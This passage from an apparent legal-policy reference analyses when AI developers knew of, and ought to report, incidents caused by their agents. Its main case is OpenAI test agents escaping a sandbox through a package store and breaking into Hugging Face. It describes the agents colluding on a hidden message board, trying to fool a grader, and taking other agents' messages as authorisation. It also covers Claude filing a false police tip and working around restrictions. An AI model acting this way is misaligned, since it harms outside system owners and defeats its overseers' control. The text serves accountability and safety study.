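On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but this creates no reporting duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government is also considering options for a "failure to prevent" offence. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. If Australia copied California's threshold, its new law would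 not cover the breach that prompted it.

### What the United States knew

A claim by Australia against the United States would need separate evidence of what American officials knew. No published account appears to show that any American agency knew of the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it. By then Australia already knew, so an American warning would have achieved nothing.

Constructive knowledge is more plausible, but only for a short period. No federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so officials would not normally have heard about this one. But on 26 August, OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face intrusion. A government that took its duty of supervision seriously could have asked the company that week whether its agents had entered any foreign systems. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach two weeks earlier, and an honest answer would have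 let the United States warn Australia up to 15 days before the email.

Australia would still have a difficult case. It would have to show significant harm, and there is no evidence that the agent reached patient records. It would also have to show that 15 days made a difference, for instance because somebody else used the flaw in that time. The stronger complaint is that the United States had no system for learning about such incidents. In late September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. The accord came too late for this incident but may give officials a better view of future ones.

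### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

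Three days earlier, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, had told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. The two statements are compatible because Orr spoke only about Australia.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

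Although the false tip did less damage than the Medicare breach, it shows a different reason to warn quickly. It left no flaw for a stranger to exploit, but detectives who believed it might have questioned an innocent person. The police could not easily have discovered that a model had invented the tip. Anthropic could have told them without examining a server, because the text should have been in its log.

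The published figure of two months combines the time Anthropic took to find the tip with the time it took to report it. Anthropic may have found the tip quickly in July and been slow to call the police, or it may have found the tip only in September and called the next day. OpenAI's delay is easier to judge because the tabled documents give both dates. Companies that disclose incidents should state when the agent acted, when somebody at the company first knew, and when the company told the people affected.

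Google's case has a similar gap. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The three companies may have heard earlier, and when they heard matters more for their safety than when the public did.

### Whom to tell, how soon and with what uncertainty

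A deployer should warn the owner of a system as soon as it has credible evidence that its agent did something there without permission. The period for giving the warning should run from the alert or log entry that a reasonable security team would take seriously, not from the end of the investigation. If nobody read the alert, the period should run from when a reasonable team would have read it. The length of that period should depend on what the owner could still prevent.

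**Suggested time limits; no court or regulator has set them**

| What the evidence suggests | Whom to tell | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw may still be open, or stolen credentials may still work | The owner, and the national cyber security agency if the system belongs to a public body or essential service | Within hours, and at most within a day |
| The agent changed or deleted data, or sent false information that someone may act on | The owner or recipient | Within a day |
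| The agent read non-public data, and the way in is closed | The owner | Within three days |
| It is unclear whether the agent needed permission | The owner | Within two weeks, after a check by a person |

In the first two cases, the deployer should telephone or use a security contact staffed at all hours, and keep trying until a person replies. It should report serious cases to its own government at the same time, which would also give the government the knowledge it needs to meet its duty to other states. If the owner cannot repair the flaw immediately, the deployer and owner can agree on when to make the incident public, but this discussion should not delay the private warning.

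The warning should separate what the logs show, what the deployer infers from them, and what it has not checked. If the deployer has not looked for stolen credentials, it should say so, because a hurried reader can easily take "we found no evidence of stolen credentials" as reassurance. The first message needs only the time of the action, the address of the system, what the agent did and whom to call. The deployer should promise an update by a fixed date and send it even if it has learned nothing new. If an earlier statement turns out to be wrong, the deployer should tell the system's owner directly rather than leave the correction for a blog post.

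A low threshold will produce more warnings, including some false ones, but this is tolerable because warning one owner is much less burdensome than a public announcement or a formal investigation. Regulators can set a higher threshold for reports to them, so that they don't miss serious cases among many minor ones. A company's lawyers may worry that an early warning will be treated as an admission of fault. Legislators could reduce that worry by barring claimants from using the warning itself as proof of fault, while keeping the logs behind it available as evidence.

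Under these limits, OpenAI would have phoned Services Australia by 13 August. If the agency's staff had needed the same four days to confirm the flaw, they would have confirmed it by about 17 August instead of 15 September. OpenAI would have had to admit on the call that it did not yet know whether its agent had taken credentials, and the agency could have replaced them as a precaution.

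## Judging a real failure: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. They took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible nine days after they first stole credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have all published accounts of the incident, so we can examine in some detail what OpenAI should have known and when it could have acted.

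The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software from an internal package store, which could go online to fetch packages.

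### From a note in May to an alarm in July

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents it could not open, so it tried to reach the internet through the package store. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own.

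By 26 May, agents had made the store send requests to the internet for them. On the same day, agents in an unrelated training task used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion, but it was an early case of OpenAI's agents using other people's accounts.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and are in universal time. The last column gives this reference's own judgement.

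| Date | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the package store | Around this date, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access | Alert the security team and trace where the agents had gone |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the store | On-call staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run need not stop | Stop the run and check the store for new accounts |
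| 5 July | After an outage, responders found the administrator-level compromise | Incident responders and their leaders, but the leaders did not know about the message board | Collect earlier reports and ask whether agents had got out |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed with a rebuilt store | Whoever approved the restart | Wait until the store had no usable route to the internet, and monitor the agents' reasoning |
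| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Apparently nobody | Stop the runs at the first unexpected outside request |
| 9 July | Agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service | Apparently nobody | Stop the runs and warn the customer |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected them and cut off their access | Apparently nobody | Stop the runs and phone Hugging Face |
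| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI knew of the intrusion but not of its own part in it | Check whether its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 led to the first stops at 17:37 | Security staff | Pause the evaluation soon after the alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face | Security staff | It gave the warning that day |

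The agents escaped quickly after the restart. The earliest runs that METR reviewed started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and an agent reached an outside website at 00:06 the next morning.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but it launched tens of thousands in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that other agents could read the names of folders it created in the package store, and it put a request for help in one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

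Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden code for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the code. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the code and passed.

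One long-running agent coordinated much of the early work. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files, asked one another to hold off, and vetoed plans. These conventions worked unevenly. One agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a missing file, while another gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, then went ahead.

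Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR concludes that, together, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. A risk assessment that considered only what one agent could do would therefore have underestimated the risk.

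Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. In one example from OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

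METR's counts are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, wrote most of the summaries, and METR warns that they may be too charitable to the agents. METR's researchers also read selected passages themselves, and the agents' statements about the grader are explicit.

A monitor could have detected the coordination in two ways. A second model reading the agents' reasoning would have found open discussion of attacking an outside company. A count of new folders in the package store would have shown the surge in messages without anyone reading them. OpenAI had reason to watch that count, because heavy agent activity had caused an outage in the store on 4 July.

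A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. The intrusion might have gone further if they had kept running. METR does not know why they stopped, and nothing published suggests that OpenAI stopped them because of the attack.

### What OpenAI should have known by 5 July

The evidence supports a different date for when OpenAI could have known about each of the following: the takeover of an internal service, the agents' access to the internet, and the danger to outsiders.

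OpenAI learned of the takeover of the package store on 5 July, when responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. It probably should have known roughly a week earlier. On 27 June, responders established that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. If they had then checked the store's user list, they would have found two administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening.

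Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI can reply that the leaders who handled the July compromise did not know about it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them.

That reply explains the leaders' decision but is a weak defence for the company. Courts in common-law countries generally treat an employer as knowing what its staff learn in the course of their duties. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have been wary of doing this, particularly where a law requires intent. A claimant suing for negligence would not need to combine employees' knowledge, because it could argue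 that a reasonable company would have had a rule for passing such reports to its security leaders.

The most important fact is that the agents endangered outsiders, but it is also the hardest fact for which to say when OpenAI knew or should have known. Late May seems too early, because fetching a file from a public website breaks an agent's rules but does not necessarily endanger anyone, and nothing shows that the internal team saw agents using strangers' Hugging Face tokens. However, disallowed internet access was a plausible sign of danger, so OpenAI should have found out what the agents were doing online. Its web gateway had logged the agents' first write to a Hugging Face repository, so a careful search in June could well have found that write.

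The case for 27 June is stronger. By then OpenAI had evidence of agents reaching the internet and of agents in a hacking evaluation moving through its network. Anyone who had both would have seen a serious risk to outsiders. But different staff had the two pieces, and the on-call responders had to decide what to do about scanning that, as far as they knew, was confined to OpenAI's own systems.

By 5 July, the leaders knew, without having to combine the reports, that agents in a hacking evaluation had held administrator control of the package store, which was connected to the internet. Even without knowing about the message board, they should have asked whether the agents had used that connection, and whether other agents could do so after the restart. It is therefore fair to treat OpenAI as knowing by then that these models, in this test, posed a serious risk to computers outside the company.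 A defendant does not have to foresee who the victim will be, so it does not matter that nobody could have known the main victim would be Hugging Face.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". The report's wording admits only that an earlier response was possible, while the blog post comes close to conceding carelessness. A claimant would quote the blog post, but a court would still have to decide the legal question for itself.

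### Hindsight, novelty and unknown flaws

The on-call staff on 27 June did not know which alerts would turn out to matter, though the timeline now makes this clear. Agents in a hacking evaluation scan networks because their task is to attack computers, so an alert about scanning might have looked like a sign that the test was working. This is a good reason not to blame the responders for failing to predict a break-in at another company. It is a weaker excuse for letting the run continue, since they had found that agents were communicating through a shared service and using it to reach other systems, neither of which was part of the test.

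OpenAI can also argue that nothing like this had happened before. It calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it "an unprecedented event". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack differed from anything the company had handled before, but matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

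The scale was new, and OpenAI could hardly have expected 700 agents to join an attack. But a claimant would rely on a less dramatic risk, that an agent with hacking skills would use an internet connection it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's own agents had already done the essential parts of this by July.

OpenAI's best technical defence is that it could not have repaired software flaws that nobody had found. The agents got out by exploiting weaknesses in the package store that its maker, JFrog, did not know about, and then exploited unknown weaknesses at Hugging Face. However, ExploitGym measures how well a model can find and exploit such flaws, so a developer running it should expect some agents to succeed against whatever software they can reach. The compromise discovered on 5 July had involved a previously unknown flaw, and after that OpenAI could not reasonably assume that the agents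 would find no others.

Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Hugging Face's later conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". He infers that the best models, without additional guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. His inference goes somewhat further than one incident can prove, but test designers are safer assuming that a single barrier will fail.

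OpenAI responded to the compromise between 5 and 7 July by pausing cyber evaluations, rebuilding the store, removing the shared login, blocking the vulnerable routes, restricting the requests agents could make, and reporting the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. These precautions might have been enough for a less dangerous test.

OpenAI's precautions were not reasonable for a large group of hacking agents with safeguards removed. OpenAI closed the routes it had found but left the agents with a package store that could still go online. It also restarted the evaluation without the reasoning monitors it was already using elsewhere. A reasonable developer would have waited until the agents could use only an offline copy of the packages they needed. If that was impractical, it would at least have monitored the agents' reasoning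 and the store's outgoing requests, with someone on duty who could end the test. An agent's first outside request on 8 July went to a bug-tracking page for an open-source project, which is not an obvious place for a package store to fetch software.

OpenAI has since removed the store from this research environment. The removal shows that OpenAI could do without the store, but not that leaving it in place was careless. American federal courts normally do not admit evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs, but they may admit it if the defendant disputes that the precaution was feasible.

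### What the replays can prove

OpenAI's replay suggests that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. If OpenAI was counting from when agents first extracted secrets, at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before agents shared the 14 Hugging Face user credentials they used in the attack. If it was counting from the first command on a Hugging Face server, at 16:07 on 11 July, the page might have come after agents found the credentials, but still more than twelve hours before they extracted any secrets. On either reading, staff would have had time to protect Hugging Face.

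However, they might have been too late for the customer on Modal. Agents first ran their own code in that customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July. A page "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach could have come before or after then. OpenAI should publish the exact time and the action that would have triggered the page.

The replay supports the limited conclusion that the transcripts contained enough evidence for a monitor to recognise the danger before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible even without the replay, because the agents described their plans openly. It is harder to tell from the replay what a reasonable monitor would have shown in July, because OpenAI tested the monitor it was running in August.

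For its retrospective reviews, OpenAI deliberately improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour it had found in the incident. It has not disclosed how far those improvements carried over to the monitor that would have paged staff. Judge Krylov objected that the observers in the night test at Saranda knew what to look for, and the same objection applies here.

But the basic method was available before the incident. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote in April that OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking, in which a model gains credit without doing a task as intended. OpenAI was also monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Those monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident. Unlike the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*, OpenAI had the monitoring tools and was using them elsewhere.

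The favourable result is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring has improved. But if the July version of the monitor would also have paged staff, the result is good evidence that leaving these evaluations unmonitored was careless. If only the August version would have paged them, OpenAI has a better defence for missing the break-ins, though not for ignoring the earlier warnings.

A replay also cannot show what people would have done if paged. OpenAI's new rule of pausing when in doubt might have changed the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. To find out, OpenAI would have to give the information available on 27 June to responders who do not know the outcome and ask them whether they would let the run continue.

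In OpenAI's replay, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI has not published how many runs it tested or how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless actions. Much of the permitted work in a hacking evaluation looks dangerous, so a useful reviewer has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from one on somebody else's computer.

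Stopping "most" dangerous actions may also be less protective than it sounds when agents cooperate. Suppose an intrusion takes five dangerous steps and the reviewer independently blocks 80% of attempts at each. An agent working alone would complete all five about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If 700 agents each made one full attempt alone, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 20%. If every agent could try each step and continue from steps the others had completed, success would be almost certain.

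These figures are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. They show why the reviewer should trigger a halt of the whole group after a serious attempt, not just block that action. They also show that any replay is limited because the recorded agents cannot react to being blocked. The real agents found a new way to exchange messages within days of losing the old one.

A third result, from OpenAI, concerns prevention. In a new evaluation, its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks fell more than a hundredfold, in the best case, when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's products use. This suggests that simple instructions to stay within bounds are a valuable precaution, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers.

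Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these results. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. OpenAI should let an outside group replay the runs, mixed with harmless ones, through the version of the monitor that existed on 7 July. The same group could run the monitor on the transcripts from May and June to see whether it would have raised an alarm before the evaluation resumed.

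### Stopping and warning

The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face detected them with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, while OpenAI did not notice them. Hugging Face had the easier job in one respect, because its production servers do not normally attack anything. But OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning, and would have learned far more from them than Hugging Face could from its own machines.

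On 17 July, OpenAI had another chance to discover its role. The disclosure it had just read described a swarm of agents working from short-lived test environments, apparently with software built for security research. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had found that agents in a security evaluation had taken over one of its services. A reasonable company would have checked for a connection. The available evidence included the agents' messages about the attack, which were in the package store. A search for traffic to Hugging Face would not have been enough by itself, because AI researchers use the site constantly.

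Hugging Face had already cut the agents off by 17 July, so finding the link that day would not have protected the company. But the discovery would have saved its investigators some work. They were analysing more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing whose model was responsible, and commercial AI models had refused to process the attack material. Finding the link might also have prevented the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure two days later.

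OpenAI was slow to stop the test during that attack. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03, shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read hundreds of stored secrets at 14:43, took control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Pausing the evaluation within an hour of the alert would have prevented all three. The alert concerned unusual use of credentials, and staff needed time to trace it to ExploitGym. But a developer that runs hacking agents over a weekend needs people available then who can stop them.

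OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the evidence, and disclosed its role publicly the next day. That was prompt, and much better than its handling of the Medicare breach. Its earlier failure to detect the intrusion should be judged separately. A reasonable monitor would have let OpenAI phone Hugging Face during the attack. OpenAI could also have warned Modal, which instead heard from Hugging Face on 13 July.

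### Which findings the record supports

A claim by Hugging Face would depend on domestic law. Criminal law fits poorly because the offence requires that someone "knowingly hack a website", as the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Negligence does not require a knowing hack, but a claimant must still prove causation and a recoverable loss.

The restart is the clearest cause of the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations that OpenAI launched after it resumed testing on 7 July, so keeping the evaluations closed would have prevented this attack. The link to the missed report in May is plausible but weaker. OpenAI says that the research model trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, and that training sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings. If the security team had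 closed those routes in May, the model might have been less inclined to look for new ones.

OpenAI could try to shift part of the responsibility. Hugging Face had flaws in how it processed datasets, and some of its users had left credentials where anyone could find them. A court might consider these weaknesses when dividing the loss, but they would not excuse OpenAI, since computers on the internet often have undiscovered flaws.

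The United States government is a separate case. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so most of the evident harm did not cross a border. A foreign state whose citizens or companies lost data would have to identify significant harm. Nothing published suggests that American officials knew about the escapes of May and June. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the intrusion by 16 July, but it could not yet name the source. A foreign state could criticise the lack of a rule requiring OpenAI to report the compromise of 5 July, but would struggle to show that a report would have led an agency to act within six days.

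Some evidence that could change these conclusions is still private. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The responders' notes from 27 June and the approval for the restart would be more useful to a court than the prompt. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states asked it to preserve documents, so investigators may obtain such records.

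**This reference's findings on the public record; no court has made them**

| Possible finding | Support | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Some OpenAI staff knew in late May that agents had reached the internet | Strong; OpenAI acknowledges it | Messages showing how much they saw and whom they told |
| OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service | Strong; OpenAI acknowledges it | None likely |
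| OpenAI should have known by 5 July of a serious risk to outsiders | Fairly strong | Proof that it had good reason to think the store's internet route was closed |
| The restart on 7 July fell short of reasonable care | Fairly strong | The risk assessment and approval for the restart, if they exist |
| OpenAI should have detected the break-ins while they were happening | Probable | A fair test of the monitor that existed in July |
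| OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was under way | None | An alert or message from 11 to 13 July that somebody read |
| OpenAI delayed its warning after discovering the link | None; it warned Hugging Face the same day | Records showing an earlier discovery |
| The United States breached a duty to another state | Very weak | Significant harm abroad, and earlier warnings to American officials |
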